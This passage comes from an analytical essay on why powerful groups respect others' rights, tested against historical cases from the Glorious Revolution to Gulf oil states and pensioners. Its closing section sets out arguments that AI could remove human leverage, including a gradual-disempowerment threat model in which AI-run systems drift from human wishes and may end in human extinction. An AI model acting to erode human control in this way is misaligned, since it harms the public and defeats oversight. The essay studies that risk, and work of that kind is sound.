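| Merchants resist | 9, 9 | 5, 10 |
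| Merchants stay quiet | 6, 9 | 6, 10 |

The farmers are better off staying quiet whatever the merchants do. The merchants know this and stay quiet too, so the ruler keeps the money. He would be less safe if he robbed both groups, because each would get 9 if both resisted and 6 if neither did. Each would therefore want to resist if it trusted the other to join in.

If the game goes on for years, the farmers may have a reason to help. Suppose each group will defend the other only if the other has always done the same, and income next year is worth 0.9 of income now. If the farmers abandon the merchants, they save 1 today but face the ruler alone from then on. They should help if they think he would then rob them in more than about 3 percent of years.

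A clever ruler will therefore share the takings. If he gives the bystanders 1 of the 4 he takes, the farmers gain from his thefts in most years, and they should help the merchants only if they expect to be his victims at least about one year in four. If he depends on the farmers and will never rob them, they have no self-interested reason to help.

Weingast applies his approach to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II revoked the charters of towns that elected his Whig opponents, and the rival Tories let him. His brother James II then turned on the Tories and their church. In 1688 politicians from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Because both parties had agreed on the list, each could expect the other to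 object to a breach. But later kings also needed regular grants of money from Parliament, so the list may only partly explain why they respected these limits.

Most people cannot see how the government treats everyone else. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) argues that elections help solve this problem. In its 2006 draft, each citizen knows only how the ruler has treated him or her, and nobody sees protests below a certain size. No citizen can tell whether others have a grievance, so nobody protests and the ruler keeps everything. If the country holds elections on known dates, everyone notices when one fails to happen. The results also combine what millions of people know separately about the government's performance. Voters can then threaten to rebel if the loser stays in office, which does them much less harm than rebelling would.

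Fearon thinks Acemoglu and Robinson leave this out. In their model, the vote matters because it lets a person of middle income set the tax rate, and a dictator with the same income would set the same rate.

Laboratory experiments support part of this account. In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014), one participant acted as a leader who could take money from two subordinates. Playing the game repeatedly was "far from sufficient" to deter the leader, but subordinates resisted together more often when they could communicate. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui found that small groups acting together in each role behaved much as individuals did. The stakes were small and participants faced no threat of violence, so the experiments show that communication helps people coordinate, but not that they would resist if they could be hurt for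 it.

Clear rules also help only if people agree on when someone has broken them. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, argue that a constitution never fully settles this, because each new dispute poses a new coordination problem. Everyone can see that a ruler has cancelled an election, but if he moves polling stations or closes a newspaper, his supporters can honestly say he has done nothing wrong. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, think that ordinary people can punish breaches, for instance by refusing to deal with the offender, if they share an institution that decides what counts as a breach. People can rely on one another to act on its rulings only if those rulings are clear, stable, open and general.

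Supporters sometimes punish their own side. In 1798 President John Adams signed a law that his Federalist party used to prosecute newspaper editors who supported its opponents. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, argues that enough Federalist voters thought their party had abused its powers to help remove Adams in 1800. He may be right, but Adams lost to Thomas Jefferson by only eight electoral votes, and Jefferson gained more than eight because southern states could count three-fifths of their slaves toward their electoral votes. Voters may also be more loyal to their parties now. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, and found that only a small fraction would abandon their own party's candidate because of undemocratic conduct.

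Officials have to coordinate too. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that officials will refuse unlawful orders if they expect a later, law-abiding government not to uphold what they did. A police chief has little reason to seize a newspaper in return for a promotion that the next government will cancel. Right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, but their coup collapsed within a week. Senior civil servants would not work for them, the central bank refused to pay them, and a general strike halted the city.

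So this mechanism depends entirely on leverage. Rules and elections make resistance easier to organise, and may make it unnecessary because the ruler can anticipate it. They do not protect people whose resistance would not trouble him.

### Programmes that create their own defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson asked in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both wanted to cut social spending, cut so little of it. British unions lost about a quarter of their members in the 1980s, so if benefits had depended directly on union strength, they should have shrunk too. Pierson argued that large programmes create groups with an interest in keeping them. Pensioners notice a cut at once and know whom to blame, while each taxpayer saves too little to feel grateful for it.

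In May 1981 Reagan's government proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early. Millions already drew these benefits, and within little more than a week the Senate had condemned the proposal by 96 votes to none. In 1985 the Thatcher government proposed abolishing Britain's earnings-related state pension, and in 1986 it cut the pension heavily. The scheme had started only in 1978, and few people had yet received much from it. Both leaders were popular conservatives, but only Reagan was trying to cut a programme that already had many beneficiaries.

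People also plan around a right. Acemoglu mentions an argument by the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris that policies persist because people make investments that a change in policy would destroy. Someone who has saved less because she expects a state pension will fight harder to keep it than she would have fought to get it. The staff who run a programme also have jobs to protect, and they know things about it that ministers do not.

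Other researchers think Pierson understated the role of class politics. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme studied the share of workers' wages that insurance replaced during sickness, injury or unemployment in 18 countries between 1975 and 1995. They found larger cuts than spending totals suggest, and cuts were less likely where left-wing parties were in government. These findings are compatible with Pierson's argument, since governments can find it hard to cut a popular pension and easy to cut unemployment benefit. They also suggest that programmes protect people best when they cover voters with influence.

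The mechanism stores leverage and also moves some of it to people other than the right-holders. A nurse or a middle-class pensioner may defend a programme on which a much weaker person depends, but a programme that serves only a small number of poor people gains few such defenders. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) makes a similar argument about government in general. In its model, rulers cannot commit to respecting anyone's rights while power is concentrated, because they will later want to change the law. Sharing power gives more people an income from the existing arrangements, which they will defend against rebels and against the rulers themselves.

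### Laws that the elite also need

Sometimes the powerful cannot easily take a right from others without losing something they use themselves. In 1696 the English Parliament gave people accused of treason the right to a copy of the charges and to a lawyer who could speak for them. Politicians wanted these safeguards because they or their friends might be on trial whenever power changed hands. Nearly a century later the government charged Thomas Hardy with treason. He was a shoemaker who had founded a society, mostly of working men, to campaign for votes for all men. The French Revolution had frightened ministers, but Hardy's lawyer persuaded a jury to acquit him. After two more acquittals the government dropped the remaining cases.

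Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why even an autocrat might accept limits of this kind. A leader needs supporters to win and keep power, but once secure, he is tempted not to pay them what he promised. Few people will support a leader who can cheat them one by one. If they meet in a court or council, they can learn that he has cheated one of them and abandon him together, which makes his promises believable. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, adds that an elite has to stop the state from abusing its power while still relying on it to discipline members who break ranks. An independent court could both restrain the state and discipline those members.

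However, the elite can limit who shares these protections. The ministers who failed to convict Hardy had already suspended detainees' right to demand a trial, and in 1795 Parliament widened the law of treason. Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938, described how Nazi Germany's ordinary courts went on settling business disputes while Jews and political opponents lost the law's protection. A right is safest when nobody can separate the cases of the weak from those of the powerful. The safeguards in treason trials helped Hardy because the statute applied them regardless of the defendant's wealth.

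The support for this mechanism is mostly theory and single cases, and I know of no measure that would allow a wider test.

The mechanism still depends on leverage, in this case the leverage that members of the elite hold over one another. The weak benefit because they share courts with the elite.

### Beliefs that people pass on

Convicted murderers have almost no leverage, yet Britain has not executed one since 1964. Parliament ended hanging for murder in 1965. For decades afterwards, polls showed that most people wanted it back, but MPs repeatedly refused, including by 403 votes to 159 in 1994. They gained little by refusing and risked annoying their voters, so most of them probably thought execution was wrong. That belief protected murderers in place of leverage, although keeping them alive costs the country very little.

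Political scientists have mostly studied belief in democracy. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini use the term "democratic capital" for what a country accumulates by living under democracy. They measure it by the country's past years of democracy, giving recent years more weight, and by how many nearby countries are democracies. In data on about 150 countries over 150 years, democracies with more of this capital were less likely to collapse, and autocracies with more of it were more likely to become democratic.

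The result fits the idea that habits and loyalties build up, but a long democratic past may also reflect other conditions that help democracy last. A country with strong unions and a weak army would keep its democracy longer and so score higher on democratic capital, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

Acemoglu and four colleagues used surveys from more than 110 countries to compare people of different ages, and found that those who had lived longer under democracy supported it more. Almost all of the effect came from democracies that had delivered growth, peace, public services and fairly honest government. People seem to become loyal to a system that works for them, so their loyalty may weaken when the system stops working.

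In a 2019 model by Persson and the economist Timothy Besley, people who hold democratic values are willing to make sacrifices to protest against a leader who attacks democracy. If there are enough of them, they deter leaders, democracy survives, and the values spread. If there are too few, both democracy and the values decline. In this model, the values protect democracy by giving citizens leverage. The assumption that people would make such sacrifices is reasonable, because Hadfield and Weingast cite experiments in which people punished bad behaviour even when it cost them money.

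It therefore matters who believes in a right. Elites who believe in it may respect it without being pressed, but members of the public who do still need some way to make a ruler listen. Fearon notes that liberal thinkers since John Locke have been unwilling to rely on virtuous leaders, because power is too tempting and any faction can persuade itself that it is right to keep the other side out of power.

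### Principles on the public record

In the Helsinki agreement of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect human rights, and Western governments accepted Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups that quoted the promise to their rulers. Calvert and Johnson's account of constitutional argument suggests why quoting it is useful. People who share a principle can argue that a new case resembles an old one, and an opponent who has endorsed the principle has to explain why the cases differ.

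The Soviet government jailed the leader of the Moscow group, and the group had closed by 1982. The promise became more valuable later in the decade, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and breaking the promise would have put them at risk.

The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied public criticism of governments in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. After being criticized, governments often reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. The effect of criticism is hard to measure because the worst governments attract the most of it, but a ruler can clearly make some concessions to critics while continuing to repress people in other ways. After 1890, for example, southern American states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting, because the Constitution forbade open exclusion by race.

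Embarrassment protects rights when the elite want something from the people watching, such as votes, trade or an alliance, but it then relies on those people's leverage. It can also restrain rulers who would be ashamed to break their word. Shame would replace leverage, but only for rulers who already believe in the principle or want to think well of themselves.

### Which mechanisms store leverage and which replace it

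The mechanisms differ in who must still be able to impose a cost on the elite.

| Mechanism | Whose leverage it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | The right-holders', at elections that the government accepts | Good cases, mixed comparisons between countries |
| Clear rules and elections | Citizens' and officials', if they act together | Good laboratory evidence, debatable historical cases |
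| Programmes | Beneficiaries' and staff's | Good comparisons between programmes |
| Shared laws | Elite members', over one another | Theory and single cases |
| Belief among the public | The believers' | Broad statistics with other possible explanations |
| Belief among the elite | Nobody's | A few cases, mostly of cheap rights |
| Public principles | The audience's, unless rulers feel shame | Mixed |

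The evidence is stronger for votes, rules and programmes, all of which preserve past leverage. They also depend on one another. If a government cuts a pension, its beneficiaries can vote it out. If it ignores the vote and stays in office, people know that it is time to resist. If they resist, the outcome depends on whether the government can manage without their work and taxes, and on whether soldiers and officials will obey it. De jure power can go unchallenged for generations, but it still depends on somebody's de facto power.

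Belief among the elite is the only mechanism that clearly replaces leverage, but it has the weakest evidence, partly because there have been few chances to test it. In nearly every country that Persson and Tabellini studied, rulers needed most of the population to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A democracy that lasted may have done so because its leaders believed in it, because they needed the public's cooperation, or both. Groups with almost no leverage, such as prisoners and disabled children, were mostly small and cheap to protect. There is no comparable record for a right that was expensive to honour and held by most of the population.

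## What happened to rights when leverage was lost

No country has yet stopped needing most of its people, but many groups have lost the leverage that helped them win their rights. A fair comparison has to select groups by whether they lost leverage, not by whether they lost rights. Suppose 50 groups lost leverage and only five of them then lost their rights. Historians would write many books about those five and few about the 45 that kept their rights, so a reader would conclude that groups that lose leverage always lose their rights.

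Even carefully chosen cases can mislead. Most groups that lose one kind of leverage keep another, so few cases show what happens when people have none. Leverage can also fall because someone is already trying to take a right away, as when a government sets out to weaken trade unions. The loss of leverage is then part of the attack on the right, so we can infer little about cause from its timing.

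### The American South after the troops left

After the American Civil War, Congress gave black men in the South the vote, and the army enforced it. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* summarises research by Mario Chacón, Jeffrey Jensen and Sidak Yntiso, who found that areas with troops nearby elected more black legislators. Congress then shrank the army, and the number of posts in the South fell from about 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876. Most posts closed because of these cuts, not because of local politics, so the troops probably caused much of the difference in how many black legislators were elected.

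Black southerners therefore relied heavily on other people's leverage. The army protected them, and northern Republicans wanted their votes. Both kinds of support declined gradually. The last troops stopped protecting southern state governments in 1877, but federal prosecutors kept bringing cases of electoral fraud and violence into the 1890s. In 1890 a bill to strengthen federal supervision of elections failed in Congress, and in 1894 the Democrats repealed much of the existing enforcement law. Two years later the Republicans won the presidency without carrying a single former Confederate state.

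Black voting fell along with this protection. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, reports that 75 percent of eligible black men voted in Louisiana in 1876, and 78 percent in South Carolina. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025), in *Disenfranchisement*, find that white southerners then reduced black turnout in two stages, first through violence, fraud and confusing rules, and later by adding poll taxes and literacy tests. Turnout fell more during the first stage.

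The confusing rules included laws that made voters put separate ballots into as many as eight boxes and threw out all of a man's votes if he got one box wrong. In Mississippi, politicians packed most of the heavily black areas into a single congressional district 300 miles long and 20 miles wide. Turnout there had averaged about 75 percent in 1876, even in counties where well over half the eligible men were black. It was already falling by 1884, six years before the state adopted its new constitution. No official count recorded votes by race, but Jones and colleagues inferred from comparing counties that almost no black men voted by 1896.

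The two stages came in this order because poll taxes and literacy tests usually required a change to the state constitution, which their supporters could not win while large numbers of black men still voted. In Louisiana, one loss made the next easier. New registration laws cut the number of black voters from 130,344 in 1897 to 12,902 in 1898. The state then asked voters whether to call a constitutional convention, and they approved it by 36,178 votes to 7,578, according to 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*. By 1900 the state had 5,320 registered black voters, and by 1922 it had 598.

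The new laws also had effects of their own. Naidu compared neighbouring counties across state borders, which had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes but different voting laws. Each poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 12 percent in presidential elections and by 20 to 22 percent in elections for governor. It also reduced the number of teachers per child by 10 to 23 percent in black schools, but not in white schools.

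After disenfranchisement, farmland values rose about 3.5 percent per acre and the black population fell about 4 percent. From these changes, Naidu estimates that disenfranchisement cost black workers at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained about 12 percent. The land estimates are less certain than those for schools and turnout, because when he used all counties instead of only those on borders, the effect on land values was half as large and he could not distinguish it from zero.

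Southern landowners still needed black workers throughout this period. This did not protect black people's right to vote, but it seems to have saved some of their schools, because workers could leave. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that taking away black children's "meager educational opportunities" would drive the best workers out of the state and create a labour problem. The economic historian Robert Margo found that black families did move in search of better schools, which gave local officials a reason to provide some.

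The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race, stayed in the Constitution the whole time. But it needed enforcement, and the Supreme Court accepted voting restrictions that didn't mention race. Congress was still able to base the Voting Rights Act of 1965 on the amendment. By then, millions of black southerners had moved to northern cities where politicians wanted their votes.

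### France in 1850

Frenchmen won the vote in a revolution in February 1848. That June, the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris, and the government disarmed many of the National Guard units that had sided with the rebels. Workers could still vote, but they were much less able to revolt. When socialists won by-elections in Paris in the spring of 1850, the conservative majority in the National Assembly decided to restrict the right to vote.

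France's law of 31 May 1850 raised the residence requirement for voting from six months to three years, normally proved by tax records. The Spectator noted at the time that French town workers often moved to find work, so the rule targeted them without naming them. According to The Spectator's report of the debate, the interior minister, Pierre Jules Baroche, argued that the six-month rule left elections to a "floating mass" with no interest in local affairs. The law removed about 2.8 million men from the rolls, or nearly 30 percent of the electorate. It removed about 60 percent in Paris, but no more than about 15 percent in the rural department of Côte-d'Or.

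Paris workers did not rise when the Assembly took their vote. Engels wrote in *Letters From France* that they were again "without votes, without muskets". He wanted a revolution and was disappointed, so he had no reason to exaggerate the calm. This fits the concession account well, since the workers' leverage from the threat of revolt had collapsed two years earlier. They could still have withheld their labour, which employers needed, but that was not enough to stop the law.

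The excluded men regained the vote because of a quarrel within the elite. President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte could not legally stand for a second term, and the Assembly had refused to change this rule. Late in 1851 he asked it to repeal the law of 31 May. In the message, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces in English, he argued that excluding so many men had given "the anarchical party" a pretext for trouble. The Assembly refused by a few votes. On 2 December he seized power, dissolved the Assembly and announced that all men could vote again.

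By the official count, 92 percent of voters approved his rule that month, although the authorities had printed only "yes" ballots. The new parliament had few powers, and he could dissolve it. French workers regained the vote after nineteen months because this was useful to an ambitious ruler, but they could no longer use it to remove him.

### Native nations in the Great Lakes region

The Native peoples around the Great Lakes were separate nations, so they were not an excluded group in the same sense as French workers. They had rights to land, self-government and fair dealing under treaties. For about 150 years, Europeans in the region respected many of these claims because they depended on the people who made them.

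The historian Richard White called this arrangement a "middle ground", in which Native peoples and Europeans worked out shared customs for trade, diplomacy and settling killings. Blevins's *The Middle Ground*, a summary of White's 1991 book, lists the conditions that made it possible, including weak state authority and a fairly even balance of power. The French needed furs and allies against Britain. After France lost its North American territories, the British commander cut back the customary gifts, and in 1763 an alliance of Native nations captured most of the British forts in the region. The British resumed the gifts. France was no longer competing with Britain for the nations' friendship, but the nations could still do a great deal of harm.

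The War of 1812 took away most of the leverage that Native nations still had. Britain and the United States made peace at the end of 1814, and many Native people felt that Britain had abandoned them. According to the US National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line*, Americans saw little need for military alliances with Native nations once the British had gone. Britain was also becoming less interested in furs, which Native hunters supplied, and more interested in grain. Ohio's settler population grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to more than 580,000 in 1820.

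The settlers wanted the land but did not need the people living on it. By the 1830s the federal government was moving many of the region's nations west of the Mississippi through treaties, often made under heavy pressure, and sometimes with soldiers. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a people losing both kinds of leverage at once. But growing settlement would have threatened their land even if the British had stayed, so the end of imperial rivalry does not explain everything they lost.

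Some of the treaties proved useful much later. In an 1837 treaty, the Ojibwe sold land in what are now Minnesota and Wisconsin but kept the right to hunt and fish on it. States ignored that right for most of the twentieth century. In 1999 the US Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. The Ojibwe had no power to punish the Court, so legal principle mattered, though allowing hunting and fishing was a much smaller concession for the state than returning the land would have been.

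### States that live on oil

Writers on AI often cite oil states because a government funded mainly by oil is the closest analogue to one that does not need its people's work or taxes. A few thousand workers can produce most of the country's export income, and the government can collect it from one company. A mass refusal to pay taxes would cripple a government that gets 80 percent of its budget from taxes on the public, but it might barely affect one that gets 5 percent.

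In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested three reasons. Oil governments can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people make fewer demands. They can pay for more police and soldiers. Oil wealth also may not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

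Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparisons between countries cannot show that oil weakens democracy, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differed in many ways before anyone found oil in Arabia. Their 2011 paper, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself as its dependence on resources changed, using records going back to 1800. It found no association between reliance on oil and minerals and the weakening of democracy.

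Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced effect since about 1980. They attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments took control of it in the 1970s. This fits the leverage account, because oil should make rulers independent of their people only if the rulers get the income.

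Later work has mostly favored Ross, though the dispute continues. Oil states often fail to publish data, and estimates that fill the gaps statistically instead of dropping those countries support Andersen and Ross. There is also some evidence that governments become more democratic when oil production declines. Researchers still disagree on whether oil lowers a country's level of democracy or its chance of being a democracy at all.

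This evidence bears more on whether people gain political rights than on whether they lose rights they already have, because most oil states were not democracies when the money arrived. Oil money also pays for soldiers, so it can protect a ruler even if he still needs his people. And the few workers who produce the oil can be very powerful, because the government depends on them. In late 1978, strikes cut Iran's oil output from nearly six million barrels a day to about one and a half million, and the shah fell within months.

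### Norway and the Gulf

Norway was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. Women had voted on the same terms as men since 1913. Norwegian governments took most of the oil profit in tax and put much of the money into a public fund, now worth more than $300,000 for each resident. Norwegians kept their political and civil rights, and their welfare state grew.

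This suggests that established democratic institutions can withstand a lot of oil money. But the Norwegian state still relies on its citizens. Most adults work and pay high taxes, and governments limit how much they spend from the oil fund each year. Parliament could choose to depend on the fund instead, but voters have good reason to object. Venezuela also had competitive elections for 40 years while it lived on oil, and then lost them under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, so a long record of elections does not guarantee that they will last.

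Kuwait's ruling family once depended on merchants for customs duties and loans. In 1938 leading merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, though he closed it within months. According to the political scientist Jill Crystal, the rulers no longer needed the merchants' money after oil exports began in 1946, and the merchants largely gave up their claim to share in government in return for contracts and protection from competition. They became richer despite losing political influence.

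Ordinary Gulf citizens got a similar deal. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, they pay no income tax on their wages and receive free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs, but they have little power to remove their rulers. Kuwait's elected parliament was the strongest in the Gulf, but the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

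It is harder to say why rulers pay people whose taxes they don't need, but fear is part of the reason. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Acemoglu and Robinson would predict this response to a recurring threat of revolt, with rulers handing out money instead of extending the vote. Rulers may also feel obliged to their fellow citizens, and with few citizens and a lot of oil, they can easily afford to be generous.

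Migrant workers do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf states. They make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates, and both economies depend on their labour. Yet they cannot vote, mostly cannot form unions, and under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, have depended on an employer for the right to stay. Employers can send them home and recruit others, and many workers have poor alternatives at home. Citizens have more rights and receive more state support, although the state needs their labour much less.

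Who gets what in the Gulf therefore depends more on whom the rulers count as members of the country than on how useful people are, and the rulers can change who counts too. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage, and they have lost much of their entitlement to benefits. Migrants, though, have made some gains through outside pressure. In 2020 Qatar let most of them change jobs without their employer's permission, after a complaint to the International Labour Organization and years of bad publicity before the 2022 football World Cup.

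### Pensioners and former conscripts

Pensioners can no longer strike, and few of them could fight, but they have done well in rich democracies. In Britain the basic state pension was worth about a quarter of average earnings in 1979. The Thatcher government then began raising it in line with prices instead of earnings, and by 2008 it was worth about a sixth. Nobody's pension fell in cash terms, so there was no single cut to resist. In 2010 a new government promised to raise it each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent.

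Visible cuts are much harder to make. In 2024 Britain's Labour government took a winter fuel payment of £200 or £300 away from about ten million pensioners, and in 2025, after months of outcry, it gave the payment back to most of them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. White voters in Mississippi did not expect to become black, so this kind of self-interest did not protect black voters there.

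Votes protect pensions only while elected politicians control the budget. In 2010, Greece had to borrow from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund, which did not depend on Greek pensioners' votes. Pensioners could still vote out a Greek government, but Greece then cut pensions repeatedly, whichever party was in office.

The end of conscription is a clearer case of a right surviving the loss of leverage. The United States stopped drafting young men in 1973, two years after lowering the voting age to 18, and there was no serious effort to raise it again. Britain extended the vote to young people after this leverage was gone, lowering the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after it called up its last conscripts.

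These young people still worked, paid taxes and voted, so the state needed them in other ways, and the powerful lost little by letting them vote. High taxes on the rich, which mass war also helped produce, took more from the elite and did not last as well. The top rate of American income tax was 94 percent in 1944 and 28 percent in 1988. Governments cut it for several reasons, including worries about growth, and we can't say how much the end of mass armies contributed. But the contrast fits the idea that a right is safer when the elite would gain little by taking it back.

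### Unions

The share of American private-sector workers who belonged to a union fell from about a third in the 1950s to about 6 percent in 2024. The Wagner Act is still law, but it has become much harder to use. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York voted for a union in 2022, and three years later they still had no contract. British unions had 13 million members in 1979 and fewer than 8 million by the late 1990s.

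In Britain, some rights at work grew as the unions shrank. Workers gained a legal right to paid holidays in 1998 and a national minimum wage in 1999. These rights belong to individuals, who can go to a tribunal without a union, and Labour had promised the minimum wage to voters. But Parliament restricted collective rights in the 1980s and early 1990s, requiring ballots before strikes and banning strikes in support of other workers. These laws helped to weaken the unions, so the unions' decline was partly a result of lost rights as well as a cause.

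American workers have also gained protections, such as unpaid family leave in 1993, but a right can shrink without anyone repealing it. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has cut its value by about a third. Strong unions would probably have made that loss harder for Congress to ignore, though many states have raised their own minimum.

### How the cases compare

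| Group and leverage lost | Material support | Civil liberty | Political power | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black southerners: federal troops and northern interest | Poorer schools, but some survived | Much reduced, though slavery did not return | Almost none until the 1960s | Families could move away, which protected some schooling |
| French workers: threat of revolt | Little to lose | Reduced | Vote lost in 1850, restored in 1851 with little power | Rivalry within the elite |
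| Great Lakes nations: rival empires, then military strength | Gifts and trade declined | Most land lost | Self-government much reduced | Treaties that courts enforced much later |
| Gulf citizens: rulers' need for taxes and loans | Grew | Limited | Little, and weaker in Kuwait | Fear of unrest, shared citizenship and low cost |
| Norwegians: part of the state's need for taxes | Grew | Kept | Kept | Votes and institutions older than the oil |
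| Pensioners: ability to strike | Mostly kept, with gradual cuts | Kept | Kept | Votes, and younger people who expect to grow old |
| Young people: military service | Little direct effect | Kept | Kept or extended | Votes and low cost |
| Union members: membership and strikes | Mixed | Individual rights grew, collective rights shrank | Kept | Votes protected individual rights better |

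## The argument that AI removes the leverage

When governments stopped needing one group, they still needed others to do the work, pay the taxes and enforce their orders. Several writers argue that AI could end this dependence. Their argument has four premises:

1. The powerful respect other people's rights partly because those people have leverage.
2. This leverage consists of people's labour, the taxes they pay, their service as soldiers and police, and their ability to revolt.
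3. AI could remove each of these.
4. Nothing else would take their place.

If all four premises are true, most people's rights would become less secure. It doesn't follow that people would lose them, because the first premise is only that leverage is part of what protects rights. A stronger premise, that rights cannot last without leverage, would support a stronger conclusion, but history cannot establish that premise because no large population has ever lost every kind of leverage at once.

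### Who makes the argument

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to a world without work. He starts from their view that industrialization made elites more willing to accept democracy. Industrialists had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Crowded cities and mass armies were also a greater threat to them.

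Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. Many people would live on welfare payments and might vote for heavy redistribution, while the rich would no longer gain anything from an educated workforce. Garfinkel would therefore bet against democracy lasting. He adds that for most of the five thousand years since states first appeared, nearly all of them were dictatorships. One reader replied that Garfinkel had given no figures for how often two-century-old trends reverse, and he agreed that such figures would help.

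Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on why governments and companies invest in people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to build schools and run fair courts, because it gains when citizens earn more. If it lived on taxes from AI companies, it would gain more by helping those companies. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect trouble when the share from AI companies reaches levels like those for oil in these two countries.

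Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to take part. The importance of human participation is easy to miss, they write, because "we have never seen its absence". Firms and governments that hand work and decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. As AI replaces people, each system may drift away from what people want and make the others harder to correct. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend some of the money on defeating laws that would protect them. The argument does not assume that anybody wants to take rights away. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in human extinction.

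In Garfinkel's version, the elite keep their power and have less reason to share it. Drago and Laine also expect people to stay in charge, at least for a while, but fear that those in charge will neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the elite may lose control too, so even a generous elite might be unable to protect anyone's rights. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when AI could do half of people's work, people would still have leverage from the other half.

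The heads of two leading AI companies have made similar points. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in 2025 that democracy's balance of power depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people cannot "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He added that nobody knows what to do about it, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A few weeks later, he repeated a senior Republican's worry that capital would have "way too much leverage" (Fortune, 2026). Both men have a commercial interest in AI seeming powerful, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the argument is right.

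### Whether employers and governments would stop needing people

Workers have leverage when replacing them is expensive. AI's effect on their leverage therefore depends on whether it does all of a job or only part of it.

Suppose a nurse spends half an hour diagnosing each patient and half an hour caring for them, and the clinic earns £50 a patient. In an eight-hour day she sees eight patients and brings in £400. If AI takes over the diagnosis at almost no cost, she can see 16 patients and bring in £800. As long as there are enough patients, she is now harder to do without and her pay may rise, an effect economists call complementarity.

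Suppose a robot can also provide the care, for £5 a patient. The clinic will not pay the nurse more than £80 a day to treat 16 patients, however good she is, because the robot would do the same work for that. If the robot's cost falls to £1 a patient, the most she can earn is £16 a day. This is full substitution, in which the cost of the machine limits her wage.

People might still find work even if machines were better at everything, as long as machines were scarce. If an hour of computing time can earn £1,000 designing medicines, its owner will not use it for bookkeeping worth £40, so a human bookkeeper keeps the job. But as owners build more computers, the value of an extra hour may fall below £40, and her wage would fall with it. People could therefore still earn something, but perhaps not enough to live on, especially if demand from machines also raised the price of land and energy.

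Drago and Laine cite a guess by the researcher Matthew Barnett that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. They also cite modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one scenario, wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In another, some tasks are hard to automate, and wages fall sharply but later recover. So labour would permanently lose its leverage only if AI eventually did nearly everything, including physical work, where robots lag behind.

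Some people may always want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine reply that this gives a government no reason to pay for schools. That is a good answer about incentives, but parents who vote would give the government a reason.

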